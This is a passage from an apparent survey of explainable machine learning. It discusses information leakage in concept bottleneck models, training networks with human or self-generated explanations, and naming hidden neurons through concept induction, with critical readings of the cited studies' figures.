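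The good result on birds should also be interpreted cautiously, because swapping can't reveal a leak that all the detectors share. The detectors' outputs matched the species-level labels 95.7% of the time, although those labels match the individual photographs only about 82% of the time. The detectors must therefore often have relied on the species, and because they all learned this from the same labels, any head could work with any detector.

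Saralajew and colleagues found direct signs of this in a model that scores each concept from small patches of the photograph. Blurring the bird's head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755 on a scale from −1 to 1. For concepts about other parts, blurring the relevant part lowered the score by only 0.135. Much of the evidence for wings and tails evidently came from the head, which is a good clue to the species.

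### A tense nose and no pain

Leakage is usually invisible in an explanation, but in one study of sheep it produced a plain contradiction. Vets can use a published scale to judge a sheep's pain from its face. On this scale, a relaxed nose forms a shallow U and a very tense one forms an extended V. In *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026) built a concept bottleneck model based on the scale. Its detector scores eight states of the ears, eyes and nose, and its prediction head estimates the level of pain from those scores alone.

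The researchers examined the explanations for the first twelve test images. In six of the eleven nose regions, the model labelled the nose an extended V where the annotators had marked a shallow U. All six were in sheep that the model classified as free of pain, and the extended V, a sign of a tense nose, counted in favour of that classification. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán conclude that the unit had learned some visual cue that accompanies pain-free faces. The extended V occurs only once among the 1,941 regions annotated for the study, so the model had almost no examples of it to learn from.

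Six out of eleven proves that this can happen, but eleven regions are too few to estimate precisely how often. If the regions are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 23% to 83%. The results over the whole dataset are more informative, because the model recognised only 24% of 296 relaxed noses and gave most of them one of the two tense labels. Its head also gave the extended V more weight towards "no pain" than it gave either of the other nose shapes.

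Removing the concept labels from training left the pain predictions about as good as before. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with the annotators and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.528 without the labels and 0.524 with them. But the share of correctly named regions fell from 80% to 11%. The head still depended entirely on the eight scores, so a test that altered them would have confirmed that they drove the decision.

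The study also has an example of leakage between concepts. The model shares information among the eyes, ears and nose before it scores them, so the score for an eye partly reflects the rest of the face. Without this sharing, the model named 91% of regions correctly, but agreement on pain fell to 0.446.

### Remedies and what they cost

Rounding each concept score to yes or no before it reaches the head removes the difference between 0.62 and 0.58. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), graded scores gave high accuracy on artificial tasks where the concepts were unrelated to the label, and rounding reduced it to about 50%, as expected for such concepts. Rounding also removes any accuracy the leak was adding. The car would now stop for the officer too, and be wrong in 10 of the 100 pictures. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based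 Models* (2024) reports a substantial loss of accuracy on birds. Concepts with several values, such as colour, also have to be split into yes-or-no questions, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) counts as a drawback.

Parisini and colleagues go too far in holding that models with yes-or-no concepts can't leak by definition, provided the detector learns without seeing the final answers. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured more about digits than expected, and *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also warns of leaks through irrelevant concepts. A pattern of 112 yes-or-no answers can identify a species, even though each answer holds little information. When Saralajew and colleagues trained a new classifier on rounded scores from a model with species-level labels,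 accuracy fell only from 69.0% to 68.5%.

Moreau and colleagues penalize leakage by adding a term to the training objective that grows with the square of the gap between I(ĉᵢ; y) and I(cᵢ; y). They tested it on news articles with photographs, sorted into sport, music, food and technology. Early in training, the score for "athletic performance" separated food articles from music and technology articles, although none of the three topics has much to do with athletics. Later, the three topics had nearly the same scores. The penalty cut task leakage by 73% and lowered accuracy from 98.2% to 98.0%.

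That is a small loss, but news topics are easy to tell apart with 195 concepts. On a set of 15 bird species, the full method scored 79.3%, compared with 91.3% for an ordinary network. The penalty also needs true concept values for comparison. Here other AI models supplied them, so any errors in those values are built into the comparison.

A head that can only add up weighted scores may be too simple for the task, and training then distorts the concept scores to compensate. Moreau and colleagues replaced the weights with learned curves, so that a concept's influence can level off at high scores. This halved the error in the concepts and cut task leakage by 30%, with almost no change in accuracy. However, the head is harder to interpret, because the reader has to examine 780 curves, one for each pair of concept and topic, instead of 780 single weights.

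Some models add a side channel, made of unnamed units, to carry information that the named concepts miss, in the hope that each named score will then encode only its own concept. Mahinpei and colleagues added one such unit to their model with the missing third concept. The unit didn't reliably encode that concept, and sometimes it encoded the other two. Even when the separation works, part of the decision depends on units that have no named meaning. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) therefore penalises the model for relying on the channel, which brings back the trade-off between accuracy and explanation.

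### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Concept lists are almost never complete, because experts can't foresee everything a task will need and annotation is expensive. A model confined to an incomplete list has to be wrong wherever the answer depends on something else. It can't explain those cases any better than a leaky model can, because both lack the relevant concept.

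On this view, whether leakage is harmful depends on where the extra information sits. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Sufficiency means that the leaked part, R, holds nearly all the information about the answer, Y, that the input, X, provides beyond the concepts, C (I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)). Localisation means that what each concept contributes to the answer stays in the part of the network that people change when they correct that concept. To encourage both, training also penalises the errors the model makes after every concept is set to its true value.

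The evidence comes from a bird dataset with only 22 concepts. A model with 500 unnamed units, trained in this way, identified 73.3% of the species, compared with 47.6% for a model without leakage. The two detected the concepts about equally well, and corrections still helped the leaky model. Its head also seemed to use the concepts in the same way as the other model's. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the five largest weights were on the same entries in both heads, compared with 4.5 for two separately trained models without leakage. When the leaky model was trained without the extra penalty, the overlap was only 2.0. Espinosa Zarlenga asks in what sense the leaky model is less interpretable, and says that critics have rarely specified a sense that could be tested.

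This is a convincing argument against a blanket ban on leakage. A partial explanation of a correct decision is worth more than a partial explanation of a wrong one, and human experts' explanations are often partial too.

The two conditions are too weak. Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, later proved that correcting a concept can increase the expected error by any amount, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes. This can happen because a correction leaves the unnamed units unchanged. Suppose the car's detector misses pedestrians in dark coats, and an unnamed unit that responds to dark coats compensates. Once an engineer corrects the pedestrian score, the head receives a high score together with an active dark-coat unit. That combination never occurred in training, so the head's output could be anything. In the team's experiments,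 corrections did more harm the more the concept list left out, and the defence was written for incomplete lists. On birds, as already noted, the harm was small.

The comparison of weights is also limited because it covers only the five largest of 522 weights, and 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones. This seems to have happened often, since the leaky model was right 25.7 percentage points more often than the model limited to the 22 concepts. For at least a quarter of the photographs, therefore, the leaky model was right and the limited model was wrong. An explanation that listed only the 22 concepts would probably leave out what determined the leaky model's prediction in many of these cases.

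### When the explanation becomes false

Some of the information in a graded score is harmless because it is about the concept itself. For example, a score of 0.7 for a half-hidden red light reflects uncertainty about the light, which the head should use.

Extra information in a concept's score is harmless to an explanation if the decision would have been the same without it. An engineer can check this by replacing the score with its average over pictures in which the concept has the same true value. In the 50 pictures with a red light, the average is 0.612, which gives 0.77 for "stop". The car still stops at an ordinary red light after the replacement, so "the light was red" is a true explanation of that stop, even though the score leaked other information. In the officer's pictures, the replacement changes the decision from "go" to "stop". The car drove on because of the 0.04 difference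 between the scores, so a trace that shows only a red light fails to explain that decision.

If the officer had activated a separate, unnamed unit, the trace could show that the light was red and that something not on the list had outweighed it. That would be incomplete but true, and the engineer would learn that the list was missing a concept. If the head adds up weighted inputs, she can also calculate how much the unnamed units contributed to each decision. Benign leakage is defensible as long as the explanation includes that share, because omitting it would attribute the unnamed units' influence to the named concepts.

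Such an addition would not fix the explanation of the sheep's nose. The trace correctly showed that the extended V counted towards "no pain", but the nose was actually relaxed.

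## Does a network learn better when it is taught with explanations?

The label on a training picture gives the correct answer, such as that the car should stop, without the reason for it. Concept labels add what is in the picture, but they don't show which of those facts the answer depends on. The sheep model had concept labels and still counted a tense nose as evidence of comfort. An explanation can show which facts matter, and for about forty years researchers have tried to use explanations to make networks learn faster or make them harder to mislead.

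### Generalising from a proof

Most learning programs of the 1980s compared many examples to find what they had in common. Explanation-based learning can work from a single example, because the program uses prior knowledge to prove why the example has its label. Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, set out a general form of the method and applied it to learning when one object can safely be stacked on another.

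The program receives one example, a red box on a blue end table. The box has a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1. The program also has a definition (x is safe to stack on y if y isn't fragile or x is lighter than y) and a domain theory, which is a set of rules and facts about the subject. In this theory, weight is volume times density, and an end table weighs 5 by default.

1. **Explain.** It proves that the example fits the definition. The box weighs 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, the table weighs 5, and 0.1 is less than 5. The box is therefore lighter, so the stack is safe.
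2. **Generalise.** It works back through the proof and replaces the particular objects and numbers with the most general conditions under which the same steps still hold. The result is that x is safe to stack on y if y is an end table and the volume of x times its density is less than 5.

The proof didn't use the colours or owners of the two objects, so they don't appear in the rule. A program that only compared examples would need examples of boxes in other colours before it could rule out red as a condition.

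The new rule follows from the domain theory, so in principle the program could have worked it out without the box. The program gains a test it can apply directly to things it can measure, but any mistakes in the theory carry over to the rule. For example, a flimsy end table might weigh only 2, and the rule would still allow a box that weighs 4.

### Slopes in place of proofs

Engineers can rarely write down a complete and correct theory of how a robot's movements affect the world. In *Explanation-Based Neural Network Learning for Robot Control*, Mitchell and Thrun have networks learn the theory instead. For each action, they train one network to predict the state that follows. They then use these networks to help train another, which estimates how much reward the robot will eventually get if it takes a given action in a given state.

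Suppose the robot takes three actions and reaches its goal. The action networks go back over the episode and predict each step, which serves as the explanation. Because a network is a smooth function, the program can also calculate its slope, meaning how much the output would change if one input changed slightly. Multiplying the slopes along the chain shows how the final reward R depends on the first state:

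∂R/∂s₁ = ∂R/∂s₄ × ∂M₃/∂s₃ × ∂M₂/∂s₂ × ∂M₁/∂s₁

Here s₁ to s₄ are the successive states, and M₁ to M₃ are the networks for the three actions.

A car that brakes for a pedestrian is a simpler, one-step case. Suppose the braking network predicts that each extra metre of starting distance leaves 0.8 metres more at the end, and each metre left at the end adds 0.1 to the reward. The slope of the reward with respect to starting distance is then 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. If the colour of the pedestrian's coat doesn't change the prediction, the slope for colour is zero. One stop is enough to teach the new network that distance matters and colour doesn't, much as the proof did for the box.

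The new network has to fit both the values it has observed and the slopes from the explanation. Written out, it minimises

E = Σₖ [ (Q(sₖ, aₖ) − Vₖ)² + cₖ ‖∇Q(sₖ, aₖ) − Gₖ‖² ]

where Q is the new network's estimate for action aₖ in state sₖ, Vₖ is the target value, Gₖ is the list of target slopes and ∇Q is the list of slopes the new network has at present.

The weight cₖ limits the effect of a bad theory. After each step, the program compares the state the action network predicted with the one that occurred. The accuracy of that step is 1 minus the ratio of the error to the largest possible error. For a state several steps before the end, cₖ is the product of the accuracies of the steps in between. Three steps with an accuracy of 0.9 each give a weight of 0.73. If each accuracy is 0.5, the weight falls to 0.125, and the new network learns almost entirely from the observed values.

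This is a rule of thumb, because a network can predict a state accurately and still have the wrong slope there, just as a wavy line can pass through the right points at the wrong angle. Mitchell and Thrun leave open how generally it works.

They tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting the walls or an obstacle. They used nine theories of different quality, whose action networks had each learned from 5 to 8,192 examples. The robot needed fewer episodes to learn with explanations than without. Better theories helped more, and with the worst theories the robot did about as well as with ordinary learning. A second set of runs, in which the slopes always had full weight, showed how much the method depends on discounting a bad theory.

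The evidence is thin by current standards, with three runs per curve in a small world without sensor noise. The part that learned the rewards stored every example with its slopes and fitted a curve through the three nearest ones, instead of using a neural network, which worked less well here. Mitchell and Thrun report that a network version succeeded on a real robot, but give no figures for it.

In *Integrating Inductive Neural Network Learning and Explanation-Based Learning*, Thrun and Mitchell (1993) describe the slopes as a summary of the dependencies within the explanation. This summary helps train the new network, but a person would see only a list of numbers. Explanations can therefore improve learning without using symbols or making the resulting network easier to understand.

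### Pointing at the evidence

People can also supply the explanation. They usually mark the part of a picture that justifies its label, then add a penalty to the training objective that grows when the network relies on other parts. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, argue that this often fails because predicting the label and avoiding the penalty require different changes to the weights, which partly cancel out.

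Their method alternates between the two goals. In the first stage, the network learns from the labels as usual. In the second, it processes the same picture again with everything outside the marked area blanked out, and a small extra layer learns to make the features of the full picture resemble those of the marked area. Only this layer changes in the second stage, so the rest of the network is trained for only one goal.

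The first task was to tell whether a triangle points up or down. The second was to tell simple drawings of foxes, which have triangular heads, from cats, which have round ones. The third used photographs of indigo buntings and blue grosbeaks, two blue birds that differ mainly in beak size. The marks covered a corner and part of the base in the triangles, a piece of the head's outline in the drawings, and the beak in the photographs. The table gives average accuracy on new pictures. The older penalty comes from a 2017 paper by Ross and colleagues.

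| Task | Training pictures | Labels only | Older penalty | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles | 10 | 59.5% | 57.6% | 73.2% |
| Triangles | 100 | 68.7% | 64.3% | 87.4% |
| Foxes and cats | 50 | 59.4% | 61.0% | 75.0% |
| Foxes and cats | 500 | 75.4% | 78.5% | 87.4% |
| Foxes and cats | 1,000 | 83.7% | 81.5% | 90.3% |
| Birds | 30 | 62.7% | 67.3% | 77.7% |
| Birds | 60 | 68.4% | 74.9% | 86.0% |

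These are large gains over labels alone. On the drawings, the gains shrank to 5 points with 500 triangles and 4 points with 1,500 foxes and cats, the largest training sets. Tao and Shokri say the older penalty rarely beats training on labels alone. It did beat labels alone on both sets of birds, but the results varied so much between runs that this may be chance.

The comparison also favours the new method somewhat. Tao and Shokri tried three learning rates for each of its stages and kept the best pair, which was 0.001 for both stages on balanced data. The networks trained on labels alone used 0.01, so part of the gain may come from better settings. All the networks were small and started from random weights. A network already trained on millions of photographs would probably need less help with 60 birds.

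Marking the evidence also costs money. Tao and Shokri price a label at 1.2 cents and a mark at 3.6 cents, and conclude that explanations are worth buying. Their figures support this for very small sets. A hundred drawings of foxes and cats with labels and marks cost $4.80 and gave 79.9% accuracy, while 500 with labels alone cost $6 and gave 75.4%. But 500 drawings with both cost $24 and gave 87.4%, while 1,500 with labels alone cost $18 and gave 88.1%. Marks are therefore most useful when more pictures are hard to get, as with a rare disease.

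To test whether the marks protected networks from misleading cues, Tao and Shokri added a small square to every training picture, in a place or colour that gave away the label. The test pictures had no squares. With 1,000 drawings of foxes and cats, the networks that learned from labels alone scored 60.1%, and those that also had marks scored 72.8%. When the training pictures had no squares, the scores were 83.7% and 90.3%. The marks helped, but the networks trained with them still lost 17.5 points, so they must have relied considerably on the squares. On birds, the squares didn't lower either group's accuracy, so that test can't show whether marks protect against them. Tao and Shokri acknowledge that their method can't force a network to use only the right reasons.

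### The grey cube

Marking an area of a picture shows where the evidence is, but not which of its features matters. For example, in a coloured version of a standard set of handwritten digits, each digit has its own colour in the training pictures, but the colours are mixed up in the test pictures. An ordinary network scored 100% in training and 23% in the test. Given a zero in the colour of the training nines, it classified the zero as a nine, and a heatmap of the pixels it had relied on covered the zero. Those were the right pixels, so marking a different area would not have corrected the mistake.

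Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, in *Right for the Right Concept*, built a harder test of this kind called CLEVR-Hans. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.) The computer-generated scenes contain several objects that differ in shape, size, colour and material. The smaller version has three classes, each with 3,000 scenes for training:

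- Class 1 has a large cube and a large cylinder. In training, the large cube is always grey.
- Class 2 has a small sphere and a small metal cube. In training, the small sphere is always metal.
- Class 3 has a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere, with no misleading cue.

In the test scenes, the large cube can be any colour and the small sphere can be metal or rubber. A network that has learned "large grey cube" will do very well on scenes like those in training and badly on the test scenes.

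The researchers compared an ordinary image network with one that had two modules. The first module turns a scene into a table with one row per object and columns for properties such as "large", "cube" and "grey". The second chooses the class from the table. A method called integrated gradients explains a decision by starting with an empty table, gradually filling in the real values and adding up how strongly the output responds to each entry. The explanation might show that the decision depended on an object being large, grey and a cube.

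With both networks, a person can respond to the explanation, and training then penalises any mismatch between the two. The added penalty is

λ Σ r(Aᵛ, eᵛ) + (1 − λ) Σ r(Aˢ, eˢ)

where eᵛ is the network's explanation as image regions, eˢ is its explanation as entries in the table, Aᵛ and Aˢ are the person's corrections, r measures the mismatch, and λ divides the weight between the two kinds. The image network can use only the first kind. For it, the researchers marked the exact outline of every relevant object in the training scenes. For the second network, they supplied the true rule for each class, such as "a scene in class 1 contains a large cube". The larger version of the test has seven classes, four of them with misleading cues.

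| Network and correction | 3 classes: cue present | 3 classes: cue removed | 7 classes: cue present | 7 classes: cue removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image network, none | 99.6% | 70.3% | 96.1% | 84.5% |
| Image network, regions | 99.7% | 70.8% | 96.1% | 89.3% |
| Concept network, none | 98.6% | 81.7% | 96.9% | 91.0% |
| Concept network, rules | 100% | 91.3% | 98.8% | 95.0% |

With three classes, marking the regions barely helped. The heatmaps became clearer and settled on the right objects, but a grey cube covers the same pixels whether the network is using its shape or its colour, so marks cannot direct the network to the right property. They can still help by directing it to the right object, and with seven classes they raised accuracy by nearly five points.

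The concept network started out better but had also learned the misleading cues. Naming concepts lets people see and describe this mistake, but doesn't prevent it.

Concept corrections are less practical than the rise from 81.7% to 91.3% suggests. The researchers simulated a user who supplied the complete rule for every class, and anyone who knows the rules could program them into the second module instead. The network also relied on a first module that had learned its concepts from labelled scenes. If the unit named "grey" had responded to something else, as in a reasoning shortcut, a correction about grey would have applied to the wrong concept.

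A more realistic test used a single instruction for all scenes and classes, which was never to use the colour grey. A user could give this instruction after looking at a few explanations, without knowing the true rules. Accuracy on class 1 rose from 53.0% to 83.6%. Here a person had to notice the colour and rule it out, whereas in the 1986 example colour dropped out because the proof never used it.

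But average accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Since each class has the same number of test scenes, accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83%. The network may have begun to put too many scenes into class 1, which would raise accuracy on that class and lower it on the others. The results also varied a good deal between runs. The instruction corrected the error it described but apparently caused new ones in the other classes, which a user who looked only at the large cubes would have missed.

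### Explanations without a teacher

Because human explanations are expensive, some researchers have the machine produce its own. *IMPACTX* (Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues, 2025) starts with an ordinary image classifier. A method called SHAP estimates how much each part of a training picture contributed to the score for the correct label. A second network learns to compress the picture into a code of 512 numbers, and a decoder learns to reconstruct the map of SHAP estimates from that code. A final classifier receives the code and the first network's output. Training minimizes the error on the label plus λ times the error in the reconstructed map.

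They tried three networks of different sizes on three standard collections of small photographs. Each cell gives accuracy before and after.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 68.0% → 70.7% | 36.2% → 39.5% | 52.6% → 55.9% |
| MobileNet | 94.6% → 96.3% | 76.7% → 79.4% | 91.1% → 95.8% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 98.1% → 98.4% | 87.9% → 89.1% | 98.8% → 99.0% |

Accuracy rose in all nine cases, but it isn't clear that the explanations caused the gain. The second network has nearly the same design as the first and also learns from the labels, so the full system is much larger than the classifier it is compared with. The gain may have come simply from adding a second network. Setting λ to zero would have tested this by keeping the extra network and removing the maps, but Apicella and colleagues only tried values from 0.2 to 1.4.

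*Learning by Self-Explaining* (Stammer, Friedrich and colleagues, 2023) adds a second model, the critic, to test how useful the explanations are. The first model, the learner, trains on the task and then explains its answers. The critic tries to do the same task using those explanations, and training adjusts the learner to make them more useful to the critic. The learner also keeps training on the original task, to prevent it from producing helpful explanations that it doesn't use itself.

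For digits and chest X-rays, the learner's explanation is a heatmap, from which the critic has to predict the class. For birds, the learner proposes several logical statements for each species, such as "small and with blue wings". The critic estimates how well each statement fits the pictures, and the learner trains towards the one that fits best.

| Task | Training pictures | Ordinary training | Self-explaining |
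|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 300 | 81.5% | 81.8% |
| Digits | 1,200 | 89.8% | 91.6% |
| Digits | 60,000 | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| Chest X-rays | 1,600 | 58.7% | 61.2% |
| Chest X-rays | 78,000 | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Birds (10 species) | 30 | 66.0% | 63.8% |
| Birds (10 species) | 150 | 87.1% | 93.1% |
| Birds (10 species) | 300 | 93.1% | 96.3% |

Self-explaining helped most with moderately small training sets. With only 30 birds it appeared to hurt slightly, probably because the critic sometimes chose a bad explanation and the learner then trained towards it. With all 60,000 digits there was little room for improvement, and accuracy fell a little.

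This study also has a kind of control that *IMPACTX* lacks, in which the researchers replaced the critic with one that guessed at random. Accuracy on 3,000 digits was 93.1% with the random critic, 94.3% with the real critic and 93.8% with ordinary training. The gain over ordinary training was therefore due to the information the critic provided, not the additional training, though it was only half a percentage point.

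The effects with misleading cues were larger but less consistent. In one set of digits, a spot in the corner of each training picture revealed the digit. On test pictures without this clue, self-explaining raised accuracy from 63.5% to 79.0%, even though neither model was trained on pictures in which the spot was misleading. This is surprising because a heatmap of the spot should also have helped the critic identify the digit.

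Self-explaining failed on the coloured digits, where accuracy fell from 59.3% to 57.6%. When the researchers gave the critic a separate set of pictures in which colour was no longer a clue, the self-explaining network scored 46.0%, while a network simply trained on those extra pictures scored 87.2%. A heatmap looks the same whether the network used a digit's colour or its shape, so the critic couldn't reward the use of shape. Stammer and colleagues expect explanations in concepts to solve this but didn't test it. On CLEVR-Hans, where the learner did explain itself in concepts, accuracy with the cue removed rose from 86.0% to 90.9%.

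### Does better accuracy mean a faithful explanation?

The digits show why higher accuracy after training with explanations doesn't prove that a network now decides for the reasons it gives. *Learning by Self-Explaining* includes two tests of whether explanations are faithful to the network's decisions. One removes the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important, which should make the network perform much worse. The other removes the rest, which should make little difference.

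The ordinary network, with 98.7% accuracy, failed both tests. Removing the pixels its heatmaps marked as important did no harm (a score of −1.3), while removing those marked as unimportant did a lot of harm (23.1), so the heatmaps were nearly the reverse of what they should have been. After self-explaining, the scores were 16.5 and −0.2. The heatmaps were much more faithful, although accuracy fell to 98.0%. On the birds, accuracy rose by more than three points, but the first score barely moved, from 64.5 to 64.6. The second improved, falling from 10.4 to 6.3.

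When explanations were rewarded for being useful, a simple classifier could identify the digit from the resulting heatmaps 99.9% of the time, more often than the learner could from the pictures. This suggests that the reward led the heatmaps to carry a recognisable pattern for each label in addition to showing the evidence for it, which resembles leakage in concept scores.

The maps in *IMPACTX* may not show why the system made its decision. They are trained to imitate SHAP's explanations of the first classifier, but the final classifier makes the decision. They are also trained to show the evidence for the correct label, so when the system mistakes a cat for a dog, its map may highlight what makes the animal look like a cat. In the examples that Apicella and colleagues show, replacing the highlighted regions with noise lowered the score faster than replacing the regions SHAP chose for the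 same system. This is some evidence that the maps are faithful, but it comes from a handful of pictures and the weakest of the three networks.

In CLEVR-Hans, correcting the concept network with the true rules reduced the error in its explanations by 73%. But training directly rewarded the network for giving those explanations, so the error would be expected to fall whether or not its decisions had changed to match. The test scenes are better evidence, because a network that recognises class 1 when the cube is red can't be depending on the cube being grey. This test works because the researchers knew which cue to remove, and it doesn't show whether the network uses some other shortcut that is present in both the training and test scenes.

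*Explanatory Learning* (Norelli, Mariani and colleagues, 2022) accounts for this problem in its scoring. In its game, a network receives 32 rows of coloured shapes, each labelled by whether it obeys a secret rule, and has to label 1,176 new rows. Two rules may agree on 99% of rows, so a network that follows the wrong one can still be 99% accurate. The paper therefore counts a rule as found only if the network's labels are closer to the true rule's labels than to those of any of about 25,000 other rules.

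They also gave some networks written rules from earlier games. A network that had to write out the rule as well as mark the rows did better than one that only marked them. But the written rule was a second output, and the marks didn't depend on it. Norelli and colleagues also designed the critical rationalist network, which searches for a written rule that fits the 32 examples and then uses a second network to apply that rule to new rows. It found more of the secret rules than ordinary networks of similar size. Its explanation is part of the decision, since a different sentence would produce different marks. But the second network may have learned to apply the sentence differently from how a person would understand it.

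## Can names be given to what an ordinary classifier has learned?

Only people who train the network themselves can use concept bottlenecks or train with explanations. With a finished classifier that learned from labels alone, researchers have to search its activations for anything that matches a word. Suppose an engineer does this with the car's network and reports that one unit stands for crosswalks. She could mean that the network contains information about crosswalks, that "crosswalk" is the right name for that unit, or that the car's decisions depend on it. Each claim needs a different experiment, but papers on the subject often switch between them.

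### Concept induction

Concept induction searches for a logical description that fits one set of examples and not another. In *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026) used it to look for a name for each of the 64 neurons in the last hidden layer of an ordinary image classifier. The network sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as bathroom, highway and street, and gets about 86% of them right.

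1. **Collect examples.** The researchers run 1,370 photographs through the network. Photographs that bring the neuron to at least 80% of its highest activation form the positive set, P. Those that bring it to 20% or less form the negative set, N.
2. **Turn pictures into symbols.** People had already listed the objects in each photograph. A program looks up each object in a hierarchy of about two million classes taken from Wikipedia.
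3. **Search for a description.** The program looks for a class, or several joined by "and", that separates the two sets. It ranks each description E by its coverage, which is the number of pictures in P that fit E plus the number in N that don't, divided by the number of pictures in both sets.
4. **Try the name on new pictures.** The researchers search Google Images for the best description and run 80% of the results through the network. The name counts as confirmed if at least 80% of these pictures activate the neuron. (Any activation above zero seems to count. One caption gives a stricter threshold, but the same figures appear elsewhere under "above zero".)
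5. **Run a statistical test.** With the remaining 20%, a Mann–Whitney U test ranks pictures by how strongly they activate the neuron and checks whether pictures of the named concept rank higher than pictures found with the other neurons' names.

The search gave neuron 1 the candidate label "crosswalk". The neuron activated for 165 of 186 new crosswalk pictures (89%), compared with 29% of the other pictures. In the final test, its average activation was 4.17 for crosswalks and 0.67 for everything else, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

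The new pictures are needed because high coverage is almost no evidence that a name is right. Every proposed name had a coverage of at least 0.96, including "paper towels and jar", which scored 0.999 although none of the new pictures activated its neuron. With two million classes to choose from, some description will nearly always separate two sets of photographs. When P is small, the formula also gives a high score to a description that fits no photograph. If 20 photographs activate a neuron strongly and 980 weakly, such a description has a coverage of 0.98.

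An older method, network dissection, needs people to outline objects in the pictures. According to Lee and colleagues, it takes the area where a unit is active and the area a concept occupies, and divides their overlap by the total area they cover. A later version allows combinations such as "(water or river) and not blue", which match some units better than single words do.

### How many names held up

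Fourteen of the 64 neurons didn't respond to any photograph. Of the other 50, 20 received a confirmed name, and 19 of these names passed the statistical test. The name "building" failed because 81% of building pictures activated the neuron, but so did 73% of other pictures.

Dalal and colleagues also tried two other sources of names, GPT-4 and CLIP-Dissect. They gave GPT-4, a language model, lists of the objects in each neuron's positive pictures and in a few negative ones. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP, a vision-language model, to choose names from 20,000 common English words.

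| Source of names | Neurons with a confirmed name | Passed the statistical test | Distinct confirmed names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 25 | 14 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 8 | 5 |

The researchers rank concept induction first, largely because it produced more distinct names than the other methods. But GPT-4 named more neurons, and one of its two failures looks like a misprint, because the reported z-score of −2.4 corresponds to a p-value of 0.016, not the printed 0.164. The better argument for concept induction is that its names are more informative. GPT-4's names, such as "bedroom" and "kitchen", mostly repeat the labels the classifier was trained to give. A name like "night table", from concept induction, at least suggests a clue the network might use to recognise a bedroom.

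That suggestion is weaker than it looks, because the statistical test confirmed a different name for that neuron from each of the three methods: "night table" from concept induction, "bedroom" from GPT-4 and "dresser" from CLIP-Dissect. Bedrooms usually contain both night tables and dressers, so pictures from a web search can't show which of the three the neuron responds to.

Dalal and colleagues also value concept induction because a person can follow its reasoning, and they recommend it where provable correctness matters. However, the version they used isn't provably correct. Hitzler (2022) explains in *Explainable Deep Learning using Concept Induction* that the exact search took two hours or more per run, so his group wrote a faster program that gives up some correctness.

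Hitzler also describes applying the method to a classifier's errors instead of its neurons. His group compared comments that the classifier had wrongly flagged, for example as insults, with comments it had flagged correctly. They looked for descriptions that separated the two groups, added 1,800 comments matching those descriptions to the original 10,000, and retrained the classifier. Accuracy rose by two to five points in all six categories. Some of that gain may come from having 18% more data, since they did not compare the result with a classifier retrained on 1,800 other comments.

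### What else activates a named neuron

A neuron's name can be confirmed even if the neuron often responds to pictures of other things. The 20 neurons with names from concept induction responded to between 16% and 85% of other pictures, with a median of about 60%. The neuron named "central reservation", the strip between the two sides of a highway, responded to 96% of the pictures of central reservations and 85% of the rest. It still passed the statistical test because its activation was about twice as high for central reservations.

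Counting only strong activations helps. The same neuron exceeded 40% of its maximum activation for 20% of the other pictures, and 60% for only 3%. But the researchers don't report how many central reservations it still detected at those thresholds. Requiring several neurons to be active together also helps. Four neurons responded to skyscrapers, and all four were active together for 81% of skyscraper pictures but only 13% of others. A concept may therefore be represented by a group of neurons more than by any one of them.

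Dalal and colleagues offer these rates to users as error margins. For example, they conclude that when the "buffet" neuron exceeds 20% of its maximum, the detection is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases, because 12.4% of pictures without a buffet bring the neuron above that level. This confuses the share of pictures without a buffet that activate the neuron with the share of its detections that are wrong. Suppose 10 pictures in 1,000 show a buffet and the neuron detects all of them. It also responds to 12.4% of the other 990, or about 123 pictures, so about 92% of its detections are wrong.

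The margins also don't fully carry over to other pictures. The researchers paid people to label 1,050 photographs from the collection used for training. For 15 of 33 concepts, false alarms at the 40% threshold were more frequent on these photographs than on the web pictures. For crosswalks, the rate was 9.8%, compared with 1.5% on the web pictures.

Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the procedure with another collection of scenes and another network. Of 64 neurons, 32 received a confirmed name, and 29 of those names passed the test. The confirmed neurons responded to between 23% and 78% of other pictures. Six were called "snowy mountain", one of the ten scene labels. Another was called "broccoli and cheese", which also passed the test, though the neuron may well respond to food or kitchens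 in general.

### Naming the background in farm photographs

Object names can't describe what a network has learned if it classifies images by their background. In earlier work on farm photographs, classifiers received only a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, usually with little or no plant in it. On one crop-or-weed dataset, they labelled 91% of patches correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Uneven class sizes explained only part of this accuracy.

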